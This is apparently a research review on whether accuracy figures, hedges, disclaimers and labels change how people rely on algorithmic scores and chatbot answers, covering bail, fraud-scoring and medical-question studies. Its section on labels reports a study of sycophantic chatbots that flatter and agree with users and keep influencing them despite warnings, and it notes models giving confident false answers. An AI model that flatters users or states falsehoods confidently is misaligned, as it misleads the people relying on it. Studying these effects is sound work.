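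Bhattacharya and colleagues explain their results with a simple model in which a person compares her own chance of being right with the AI's. Without disclosure she has to use the accuracy she expects of the AI, and with disclosure she can use its true accuracy. Disclosure therefore changes her decision only when her own accuracy lies between the AI's expected and true accuracy. Someone who believes she is right 50% of the time and expects the AI to be right 60% of the time will follow it, but will stop if she learns that it is right only 20% of the time. If she learns that it is right 60% of the time, she will keep following it.

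A general caveat cannot correct a reader's wrong belief about how accurate the score is. A reader who wrongly expects 60% accuracy can accept that "the AI can make mistakes" and still expect 60%. People who expect more of AI than these participants did would have a larger error to correct when a system is mediocre.

In the model, people know their own accuracy, but these participants did not. Those using the good adviser were about 60% confident in their first guesses on average, but were right only 37% of the time. A disclosed accuracy of 60% therefore looked no better to them than their own judgement. They scored 46%, but would have scored 60% if they had submitted the AI's guess every time. An accuracy statement corrects people's estimate of the AI's accuracy, but not their overconfidence in their own judgement.

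### What to do when the reviewer and the score disagree

Suppose that a reviewer makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 65% of the time on her own. The score is right with probability s, whichever answer is true, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. With h for her own accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

chance that the score is right = s(1 − h) / [s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)].

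If a score is 90% accurate, a reviewer is 65% accurate, and their errors are independent, the score is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.90 × 0.35 = 31.5% of cases. The reviewer is right and the score wrong in 0.65 × 0.10 = 6.5%. They therefore disagree in 38% of cases, and the score is right in 83% of those.

| Accuracy of the score | Chance that the score is right when they disagree | Chance that both are right when they agree | Best policy in a disagreement |
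|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 69% | Keep her own answer |
| 65% | 50% | 78% | Either |
| 90% | 83% | 94% | Follow the score |

A reviewer who knows only her own average accuracy and the score's can do no better than always follow whichever is more accurate. Guo and colleagues use this policy as their baseline for judging reliance. Misjudging the score's accuracy can therefore lead her to follow the wrong one. If she is right 65% of the time and mistakes a 55% score for a 90% one, she follows it in every disagreement and her accuracy falls to 55%. If she mistakes a 90% score for a 55% one, she ignores it and stays at 65% when she could have reached 90%. Unlike a general caveat, a stated accuracy figure can move her in the right direction in both cases.

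Even the score that is 55% accurate is useful, though it should never change the reviewer's answer by itself. She is right in 69% of the cases where the score matches her answer and 60% of those where it doesn't, so she could spend her checking time on the mismatches.

Her 65% is also an average over easy and hard cases. If she recognises a type of case that she gets right 95% of the time, she should keep her answer even when the 90%-accurate score disagrees, because she will be right in 68% of those disagreements. This works only if her confidence is a good guide to her accuracy, and for the lie-detection participants it was a very poor one.

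Now suppose that the score and the reviewer tend to be wrong on the same cases. With a 90% score and independent errors, both are wrong in 3.5 cases out of 100. If that rises to 8, the score alone is right in 27 cases and the reviewer alone in 2, so when they disagree she should trust the score even more, at 93%. Correlation never changes which of the two she should follow, because the difference between those two counts always equals the difference in accuracy, here 25 cases. But it makes agreement less reassuring, because more of their shared mistakes pass without a disagreement to alert her. About 6% of the answers they agreed on were wrong when their errors were independent, and now 11% are.

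The lie-detection data suggest that people and automated advisers make mistakes on the same cases often enough to worry about. Participants' first guesses were right 28% of the time on the poor adviser's transcripts, compared with 41% and 37% on the other two sets. The transcripts that misled GPT-4 may have misled people too, but each set had only five transcripts, so the difference could be due to chance in which ones were selected.

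The calculation also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted an AI lie detector less the higher its confidence that someone was lying, apparently because they did not want to make the accusation. Their distrust reduced accuracy, but it could still be reasonable, because an 83% chance of being right justifies an accusation only if a false one is less than about five times as bad as a missed lie.

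### The stated figure and the reviewer's own experience

Reviewers who learn how their cases turned out can judge the score's accuracy from those outcomes as well as from the stated figure. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) compared the effects of stated and observed accuracy in three experiments with about 3,800 online workers.

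Participants read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. In the first experiment, some participants learned nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier cases. The researchers had built four models with these accuracies, but they chose 40 cases on which all four made the same predictions, 80% of which were right.

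Over the first 20 cases, people told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people told 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often participants switched when they disagreed with the model. Each participant then saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. Over the next 20 cases, the stated figure still mattered, but accounted for only 1.4% of the variation. Paying participants for correct answers made no detectable difference.

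Participants who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80% followed it slightly more afterwards, as did every other group. This is probably because the screen also showed them their own accuracy. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model, so most learned that it was better than they were. The lie-detection participants lacked this information. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to make predictions themselves before they use a model, so that they can find out how good they are.

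An exception was people in the second experiment who had read "90%" and then saw the model get only 55% right. They did not come to rely on it more, even when they had done worse than 55% themselves. After people saw these poor results, it no longer made a detectable difference whether the stated figure had been 60% or 90%. In the third experiment, which compared 50% and 90%, the stated figure still had an effect after poor results, so experience with a model weakens the figure's influence but does not necessarily remove it.

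A reviewer's early experience with a system can also mislead. A system that is right 80% of the time has about a 9% chance of getting 13 or fewer of its first 20 cases right, which could lead a reviewer to put its accuracy at 65% or lower. The stated figure rests on many more cases, but those may differ from the cases under review. All four figures in the first experiment were correct for the earlier data but off by 10 to 20 percentage points for the 40 cases that participants judged. Likewise, the insurer's fraud software might have been right on 80% of last year's claims but do much worse after a change in baggage handling or in fraudsters' methods. An accuracy statement should at least include when the system was tested and on what kind of cases.

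### Modest figures that raise agreement

In an experiment reported in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), stating a low accuracy figure increased participants' reliance on the model's predictions, although one might expect it to work as a warning.

Online workers judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or invented. On their own they were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance. Showing them a label from software that was 87% accurate raised this to 61.9%, and also telling them the software's accuracy raised it to 74.6%. The accuracy statement improved their judgments more than the label had, because people who saw only the label had often ignored it when it was correct.

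Lai and Tan then told other participants, falsely, that the same labels were about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Agreement with the labels fell slightly as the stated accuracy fell, but even people who read "50%" followed the labels significantly more than people who read no figure. Following labels that are 60% accurate is sensible for someone who is right half the time, but 50% accuracy in a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss, so that figure gave readers no reason to rely on the labels more.

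Perhaps any number makes software look tested and official. In the same experiment, highlighting random words in the review also made people follow the label more, which offers some support for this. Adding that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times" lowered agreement by about ten points, back to roughly where it was with no figure. Bhattacharya and colleagues also gave their figures as a count, which may partly explain why low figures reduced reliance in their experiment.

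Stating a score's accuracy does not reliably change how much reviewers rely on it. Yin and colleagues found no clear difference in reliance between people told the accuracy was 60% or 70% and people told nothing. In a later experiment on deceptive reviews, reported in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), an accuracy statement did not significantly raise agreement with the labels. The low-accuracy notice added to Wisconsin's warnings did not change bail decisions. An organisation that expects a low accuracy figure to make reviewers discount the score should check that it does.

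Explaining the figure more clearly may not be enough either. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies could make a stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily improve reliance or joint performance.

A high accuracy figure can improve a reviewer's decisions overall but lead her to miss more of the software's errors. Suppose a score is right in 90 cases out of 100. Without a figure, the reviewer follows 81 of the right scores and 6 of the 10 wrong ones, and makes 85 correct decisions. After reading "90% accurate", she follows 89 right scores and 9 wrong ones, and makes 90 correct decisions. Her over-reliance has gone up by half, and she now catches one of the software's errors instead of four. If the insurer keeps her to protect honest customers from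 wrong fraud labels, the three extra errors she misses could matter more than the eight right labels she no longer rejects. Lai and Tan describe this as a trade-off between human performance and human agency. A reviewer who agrees with nearly everything adds little, and the high figure gives her good reason to agree.

### Describing where the system fails

Since an average figure does not show which labels are wrong, Cabrera, Perer and Hong's *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes describing how the system performs on recognisable groups of cases. Drawing on earlier research, they say these behaviour descriptions should be actionable, so that people know when to rely on the system and how to override it, and simple enough to remember. They should also be significant, covering only failures that are common or have serious consequences, since people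 can't keep a long list of exceptions in mind.

Suppose the fraud label is right on 80 of 100 claims: 8 of the 20 without a receipt and 72 of the 80 with one. A handler who is right 65% of the time and reads "80% accurate" should follow every label, which gives her 80 correct decisions. If she instead reads that the label is wrong on most claims without a receipt, she can follow it on the 80 with receipts and decide the other 20 herself. She then gets 72 of the 80 right and, if she is as accurate as usual, 13 of the 20, for a total of 85.

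Unlike the software's confidence in a particular label, this text does not depend on the software detecting its own mistakes. The organisation has to find out by testing which kind of claim the software scores less accurately, and the handler has to notice when a claim is of that kind. If the sentence were printed only on claims without a receipt, she would not have to remember it, and it would become a case-level caveat.

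The gain depends on her being more accurate than the score where the score is weak. If claims without receipts are hard for everyone and she too is right on only 8 of the 20, she ends up at 80 again after doing more work. The lie-detection participants would have been close to this position, because on the five transcripts where the AI was right 20% of the time, their own first guesses were right only 28% of the time.

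## Warnings on language-model answers

Chatbots usually answer in prose, so the answer itself can include a caveat. "I'm not sure, but it seems like the answer is no" opens with a hedge, a phrase that expresses doubt about this particular answer. A hedge is a case-level caveat in words, whereas a standing disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is a general caveat. Readers need some kind of caveat because language models, the software behind chatbots, can produce a false answer that is as fluent and confident as a true one. Researchers call these plausible but false answers hallucinations.

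### Hedged answers to medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a September 2023 experiment in which 404 online workers in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers attributed to a fictional "AI system A", with links to sources. The researchers had collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and they chose the questions so that four of the answers were right and four wrong. A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the internet.

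One group saw plain answers that began with "Yes" or "No". In the second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like" or "I'm not certain, but I would guess". In the third group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like" or "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise identical. The hedges looked like caveats about particular answers, but they contained no information about which answers were wrong because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge.

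| What participants saw | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Half the answers with an impersonal hedge | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| Half the answers with a first-person hedge | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI significantly less often than those who saw plain answers, and were right significantly more often. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. The two wordings did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than an impersonal hedge is weaker than it appears from the table.

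The group without the AI did best and spent less time on each question than the group with plain answers. Its members reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the plain-answer group. The AI was right only half the time, and the hedges mostly undid harm it had caused.

An exploratory analysis separates the questions the AI answered correctly from those it answered incorrectly. The figures are the shares of final answers that were correct.

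| Wording | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both hedges reduced over-reliance more than they increased under-reliance, so they help when the AI is right half the time. The first-person hedge gained 8.4 points on wrong answers and lost 3.0 on right ones, a ratio of 2.8. By the break-even condition, randomly placed hedges with this effect would stop helping once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. For the impersonal hedge, the ratio is 1.3 and the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough because the percentages are estimates from small groups, but many systems in use would be right more often than either limit.

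### Doubting the answer or doubting the system

Kim and colleagues attribute the stronger effect of the first-person hedge to engagement, since earlier research found that people pay more attention to first-person messages. But engagement alone doesn't explain why the first-person hedge had the smaller effect on the answers that contained it. Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, agreement was 6 points lower for answers with a first-person hedge and 14 points lower for answers with an impersonal hedge.

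The first-person group did better partly because of how it handled answers without a hedge. When those answers were wrong, this group was right 44% of the time, compared with about 33% in the other two groups that saw the AI's answers. Reading "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people warier of all of them.

Participants' explanations fit this reading. Among those who saw first-person hedges, 21% attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or that the AI had found conflicting or unreliable information. Blaming the AI, unlike blaming the question, gives people a reason to doubt its next answer. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future. Kim and colleagues did not test this pattern directly, and with about 90 people in each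 group, it could be due to chance.

If the pattern is real, a first-person hedge partly works by making people doubt all of the AI's answers, including the unmarked ones. That helped here because the AI was so often wrong, but with an accurate system it would lead people to reject correct answers. The effect of an impersonal hedge is more confined to the answers it marks, so its value depends more on whether those answers are wrong. Suppose the insurer's handlers responded to hedged fraud labels as these participants responded to hedged answers, and the software was right on 80 of 100 claims and hedged 20 of its labels. With impersonal hedges, handlers would decide about 81 claims correctly if the hedges fell at random, and about 84 if 14 of them fell on wrong labels. With first-person hedges, the same improvement in placement would raise the total only from about 82 to 83.

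Earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite found that language models' expressions of confidence and doubt matched their accuracy poorly, so their hedges may not appear on the answers that need them. Hedging only some answers could also make the others look safer than they are. People in the impersonal group agreed with unhedged answers 85% of the time, compared with 81% for people who never saw a hedge, although this difference may be due to chance.

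### A standing disclaimer on logic puzzles

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a standing disclaimer on 400 online participants who received advice from the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants answered two five-option logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another from photographs. For each question, they gave their own answer, read the model's advice and answered again. On the reasoning questions, the researchers showed right and wrong advice equally often.

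One group saw plain advice with a short explanation. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and added that the AI might lack information about the person's context. For a third group, the researchers used red or pink to highlight words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group saw reasoning that supported an answer but had to work out the answer themselves.

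Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The p-values compare each group with the plain-advice group on the reasoning questions.

| Advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With disclaimer | 44% (p = 0.05) | 29% (p = 0.2) |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% (p = 0.01) | 48% (p = 0.1) |
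| Without a stated answer | 37% (p = 0.002) | 42% (p = 0.2) |

The other two interventions reduced over-reliance more than the disclaimer did, but they also seem to have increased under-reliance. With the disclaimer, people followed correct advice 1.6 times as often as wrong advice, compared with 1.2 times with plain advice. This was the only significant improvement in that ratio (p = 0.04), and Bo and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so it is modest evidence that a standing disclaimer can make people more selective.

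Participants could not follow much of the disclaimer, because the researchers had told them not to consult outside sources. They also spent about as long on the advice as people who saw no disclaimer. At most, the disclaimer may have prompted a quick second look at the puzzle, which was still on the screen and contained everything needed to solve it.

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Each question had five options and only 36% of first answers were right, so people who rejected wrong advice would often keep a wrong answer of their own. If the disclaimer reduced over-reliance by 12 points whether or not the first answer was right, final accuracy would rise by only about two points, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

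Participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice. Across the four groups, confidence on the reasoning questions rose more when people had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly (p = 0.02). This is a problem in practice because a reviewer who feels surer of a mistake is less likely to ask a colleague. The disclaimer helped somewhat. Among people who followed the advice, only those who had seen the disclaimer gained significantly less confidence from wrong advice than from right advice. The disclaimer had no such effect on the jar questions.

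### Reliance without a record of doubt or checking

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (June 2026), Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for practical tasks. They were interested in systems that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's customer service chatbot, but found few direct studies of these, so most of their evidence comes from related settings, including the experiments by Kim and Bo.

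Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. By their classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. If a warning has no effect on reliance, researchers usually can't tell whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Each failure needs a different remedy. A brighter disclaimer might help someone who didn't notice the first one, but it wouldn't help someone who looked for the right answer and couldn't find it.

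Self-reports of reading sources can be unreliable. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants in the groups with AI said they had read the linked sources for 64–72% of answers, but they clicked a link for only 31–35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles.

The review found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covered. Blanchard and colleagues explain that such warnings remind people that errors are possible but do not direct them to the answers most likely to be wrong or make those answers easier to check. They add that companies often advertise the same system as reliable, which may cancel out the warning.

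General warnings failed in two trials. Kıyak and colleagues (2026) gave medical students ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses, with or without the standard warning that it can make mistakes, and the warning did not change how they used the advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) tried to discredit AI as a source before people read false claims it had generated. People became more sceptical of AI in general, but the specific claims influenced them just as much.

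Of the 18 studies, only these two trials and Bo and colleagues' experiment tested a general disclaimer, so any conclusion about general warnings depends on three studies. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the disclaimer changed how people used the advice but not how accurate they thought it was. For the disclaimer at least, this seems to contradict Blanchard and colleagues, who present the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. A fairer summary is that general warnings sometimes have a small effect and often none, which also fits Vicente and Matute's mixed results with tissue samples.

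Such effects may be weak partly because users already know the information in a general disclaimer. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people from a London university use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. The participants knew about hallucinations, and many said they would need to check any answer with real consequences. But when an answer included citations, most took the citations as sufficient proof and did not open them.

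In a study by Seymour and colleagues, one participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and judged a citation reliable because it appeared to come from a health service organisation. When the interviewer asked what the cited page was about, it turned out to be a training course on talking to people in distress, with the word "thyme" in its name. The participant began to doubt the answer but still found it plausible. The researchers argue that small-print disclaimers treat mistakes as a superficial problem, and that designers should instead help people recognise wrong answers. The study was small and did not compare people with and without a disclaimer, but it shows that people can know they should check an answer and still not do so.

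### Labels people remember

Researchers have also tested whether a label reduces a chatbot's influence on people's opinions. Questions of opinion may have no right answer, so a change of opinion is not necessarily over-reliance.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a label that identified the chatbot as AI. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it correctly afterwards. The experiment was precise enough to rule out a label effect of more than about 3.7 points in either direction. Most of the trials discussed so far were too small to distinguish a weak effect from none, so this is unusually good evidence that a label people notice and remember can still make almost no difference. However, the label did not mention errors,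 and telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce persuasion.

Even a specific warning may not work. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people on chatbots that tend to flatter users and agree with them. The researchers compared no label with three labels. The mildest disclosed that the system was AI, the next warned that it was sycophantic, and the strongest added that sycophancy could harm relationships and well-being. The labels changed how people saw the system and reduced their dependence on it, but did not make them less susceptible to its influence.

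The two results may differ because readers can correct for advocacy more easily than for flattery. Someone who learns that a chatbot is arguing for a policy knows which way it is pushing and can discount its arguments. But a reader who learns that a chatbot flatters people still has to decide whether it is flattering her now or she is in the right. This is only a guess, because the experiments differed in many other ways.

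### Whether disclaimers make a system seem honest

Some critics of disclaimers argue that they backfire, because a system that admits its limits seems honest and people then trust it more. Todkar (2026) makes this argument in *The Transparency Trap*, based on a survey of 52 people, most of them highly educated. Each rated about ten short texts on finance, medicine or AI, some with no disclaimer and others with one at the top or bottom. One respondent said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased the respondent's confidence in the information.

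Such comments show that some people may react this way, but the ratings do not show that disclaimers increase trust. Todkar measured only what people said about the texts, and the placement of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much they said it had influenced them. That question was also a poor measure, because people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 when there was one. The claim requires a comparison of trust with and without a disclaimer, which Todkar does not give, although it compares trust between subjects.

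Larger experiments offer little support for an honesty effect. Kim and colleagues measured trust on a five-point scale covering a system's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Average scores were 3.90 for plain answers, 3.86 for answers with first-person hedges and 4.00 for answers with impersonal ones, and the differences were not significant. These averages could still hide an honesty effect if hedges raised perceived integrity but lowered perceived ability. A few participants did suspect that the system hedged "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful", but a majority of those who saw hedges (102 of 186) thought the system had been unable to answer the question.

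In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the disclaimer led people to rate the advice as less helpful and to follow wrong advice less often. It made no significant difference to how accurate they thought the advice was. If the disclaimer made the AI seem more honest, this was not enough to increase over-reliance.

*Always Check Important Information!* (2025) reports three experiments on how disclaimers affect readers' perceptions of AI-generated science texts and their authorship. Measuring perceptions can help show whether a disclaimer improves a system's image, but not whether readers then accept more of its errors.

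The closest support for the honesty claim is still the finding that explaining why a target-detection aid erred made students rely on it more, though they were regaining trust after watching it fail. Blanchard and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether users see disclaimers on organisations' chatbots as credible or manipulative. Some readers probably find a disclaimer reassuring, but there is no good evidence that this happens often enough to raise average reliance. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same answers with and without a disclaimer, ask about honesty and competence separately, and count how many wrong answers they accept.

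### From a sentence to a number

The jar questions are the best guide to how a standing disclaimer would affect a numerical rating, because the advice there was a number. The disclaimer reduced the average weight people gave the advice (p = 0.03), but they became no better at telling good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues counted advice as helpful if it was closer to the truth than the participant's own first estimate. Reliance, measured by how often people moved more than halfway to the advice, fell from 80% to 74% for helpful advice and from 61% to 53% for unhelpful advice. Neither fall was significant, and they were about the same size, which suggests that people discounted all the advice a little.

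The disclaimer may have worked better on the reasoning questions because people could check the explanation against the puzzle, whereas they couldn't check an estimate of the beans in a jar by counting the hidden ones. A disclaimer might therefore prompt a useful second look from the claims handler, who has a receipt and an airline report to consult, while a judge with a risk score is more likely to discount every score by a similar amount.

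Kim and colleagues' results apply more readily to labels than to ratings. Readers either accept a medical answer of "yes" or "no" or they don't, much as they would a label such as "fraud risk: high". But the hedges in these experiments replaced the first word of the answer, so people had to read the hedge to reach the answer. A grey sentence under a label is easier to skip. The nearest equivalent would be changing the label itself, for example to "fraud risk: unclear, possibly high", which the experiments did not test. The first-person wording also depends on people treating the chatbot as a speaker. A score has no obvious speaker, so "I'm not sure" might seem odd beside it and have a different effect.

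A prose answer contains separate claims, any of which might contradict another or conflict with what the reader knows. A hedge can show which claim is doubtful, as in "the drug is safe for adults, but I'm not sure about children". An automated score combines its evidence into one number, so a caveat can only cast doubt on the whole score, unless the reviewer also sees that evidence.

A score may already express uncertainty. If software gives claims a 70% risk of fraud, about three in ten of them should be legitimate even when the software works perfectly. The caveat "This score may be inaccurate" is meant to warn that the true risk might be 50% or 90%. A claims handler could easily think it refers to the 30% chance of no fraud that the score already includes, or count that uncertainty twice and treat a 70% risk as an even chance. A range, such as "between 50% and 90%", would at least make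 clear that the caveat is about uncertainty in the score itself.

*Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice* (Jonaityte, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment that could add evidence on numerical advice. Participants from European Union countries saw a recommended division of money between cash, bonds and shares, with or without a short disclaimer, and then chose their own. The February 2026 draft labels its results as simulated placeholders, so it does not yet show what effect the disclaimer had. The final results will show how far people moved from the recommendation, but not whether moving away from it was a better decision, because everyone saw the same recommendation and there was no correct division to compare it with.

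## Reviewers who already discount the score

Most of the experiments so far began with people who relied too much on an aid, so there was plenty of over-reliance for a caveat to reduce. But many professionals already reject much of what a score recommends.

The break-even condition does not depend on the reviewer's starting rates, but those rates limit how much a caveat can help. Suppose the insurer's fraud label is right on 80% of claims. If a handler follows 90% of the wrong labels, a caveat that stopped her following any of them would make up for a drop of about 22 percentage points in how often she follows right ones. For a colleague who follows only 20% of the wrong labels, the same caveat would make up for a drop of only five points. If her rate of following right labels fell further than that, she would decide more claims wrongly than before.

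### Preferring algorithms and abandoning them

Two well-known sets of experiments seem to disagree about how much people rely on algorithms at first. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between an algorithm's estimates and a person's, either their own or another participant's. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it less often, although it was more accurate on average than a single participant, and they were more tolerant of human mistakes.

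Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 people looked at a photograph of someone who weighed 164 pounds, guessed the person's weight, read the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Two further experiments used other tasks, again with identical advice under both labels.

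| Task | Weight of advice, "algorithm" | Weight of advice, "other people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting a song's place in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whether someone would like a date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight.

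The two findings are compatible because they concern different stages of using an algorithm. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants either preferred the algorithm or had no preference until they saw how it performed. Logg's participants never saw how theirs performed. A person can therefore favour an algorithm at first and turn against it after seeing it fail.

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on whose judgement they would use instead. Logg and colleagues reused some of Dietvorst's materials with 403 people, who chose which estimate would determine their bonus. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be confidence in oneself, which a statement about the software does not correct.

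The penalty for bad advice can also be quite small. In the crowd-counting experiments by Bogert and colleagues, participants gave bad advice about 11 points less weight than good advice when it came from a crowd, and about 14 points less when it came from an algorithm. Labeling advice as an algorithm's raised its weight by more than that three-point difference, so participants probably still gave slightly more weight to bad advice from the algorithm than to bad advice from the crowd.

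People who prefer algorithms can still use them too little. In another of Logg's experiments, 671 people learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice drew on estimates from 314 people. They gave the single person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34. Logg and colleagues calculate that the best weights would have been 0.5 and 1, so participants fell much further short with the algorithm. Their estimates show that they needed to follow the algorithm more, even though asking them which adviser they preferred would have suggested that they needed a caveat about it.

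Experts may discount advice even more. Logg and colleagues gave the same four questions to 301 online workers and 70 American national security professionals, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs. The professionals gave advice little weight, whether it came from an algorithm or from people, and their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers' when it came from an algorithm. But the accuracy comparison covers only three events. One of them, sanctions in response to a cyber attack, happened after the advice put its chance at 12%. On the study's error measure, where lower is better, the advice averaged 0.68, while answering "50%" every time would have scored 0.5. Results from three events with advice of such uneven quality can't show how much accuracy experts usually lose by ignoring algorithms.

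De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, suggest that the type of task also matters. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle find out the answer now, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what someone will do. Every predictor of human behaviour makes mistakes, so a reviewer who learns the outcomes will eventually see the software get one wrong.

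### Bail judges who override the recommendation

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Before each hearing, the judge received a report with separate scores for the defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest. The report also recommended release or, in about 16% of cases, detention.

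Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, so the judges paid some attention to this advice. But 54% of defendants with a detention recommendation went free, and 12% of those with a release recommendation stayed in jail. Overall, judges overrode 18% of the recommendations.

A judge might override the software because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she thinks it has misjudged this defendant. Only the second reason is a disagreement about accuracy. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with software that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 85%, they estimated how many missed court dates and new arrests would have followed from releasing the 85% with the lowest scores. Since both release the same number of people, any difference in outcomes comes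 from which defendants the judge chose.

On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the software and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, with a margin of error of about 28 points.

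Better and weaker judges overrode the software about equally often and for similar defendants, so override rates do not identify the better judges. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the software did not have. In a survey by Angelova and colleagues, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

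Angelova and colleagues' detailed description of the judges' report includes no written warning about the scores. Adding "this score may be wrong" would give good and bad judges the same reason to override. If the warning only led judges to make more overrides of the kind they already make, about nine in ten would do worse.

In about 10% of cases, the report contained something close to a case-level caveat. A pretrial officer had noted aggravating factors that the software did not consider, such as a threat to the community. These notes helped predict misconduct, but the weaker judges gave them too little weight and gave too much weight to less informative facts, such as an out-of-state address. So even a useful note about a particular case may not help the reviewers who most need it.

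### When following the score protects the judge

Judges may discount a score even when they believe it. In Kentucky, pretrial officers could tell judges by phone whether a 12-question checklist rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. The checklist rated 90% of defendants low or moderate, but judges released only 32% without money bail. In June 2011, a new law recommended no money bail for anyone rated low or moderate. The checklist stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

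*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares decisions in about 131,000 cases before and after the law took effect, with high-risk defendants as the comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. Releases without money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this rise may have come from the rating itself, because the law also required judges to consider it, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used the rating in about 80% of cases. For defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk, Albright attributes a rise of 30–40% to the recommendation alone.

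Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame for a bad outcome. As the Minneapolis Fed explains, a judge's mistake is visible only when she is lenient and the defendant then misses court or commits a crime. Nobody can tell whether a person held in jail would have behaved. In Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

chance of misconduct × cost of a visible mistake > chance that bail keeps the person in jail × cost of jailing someone.

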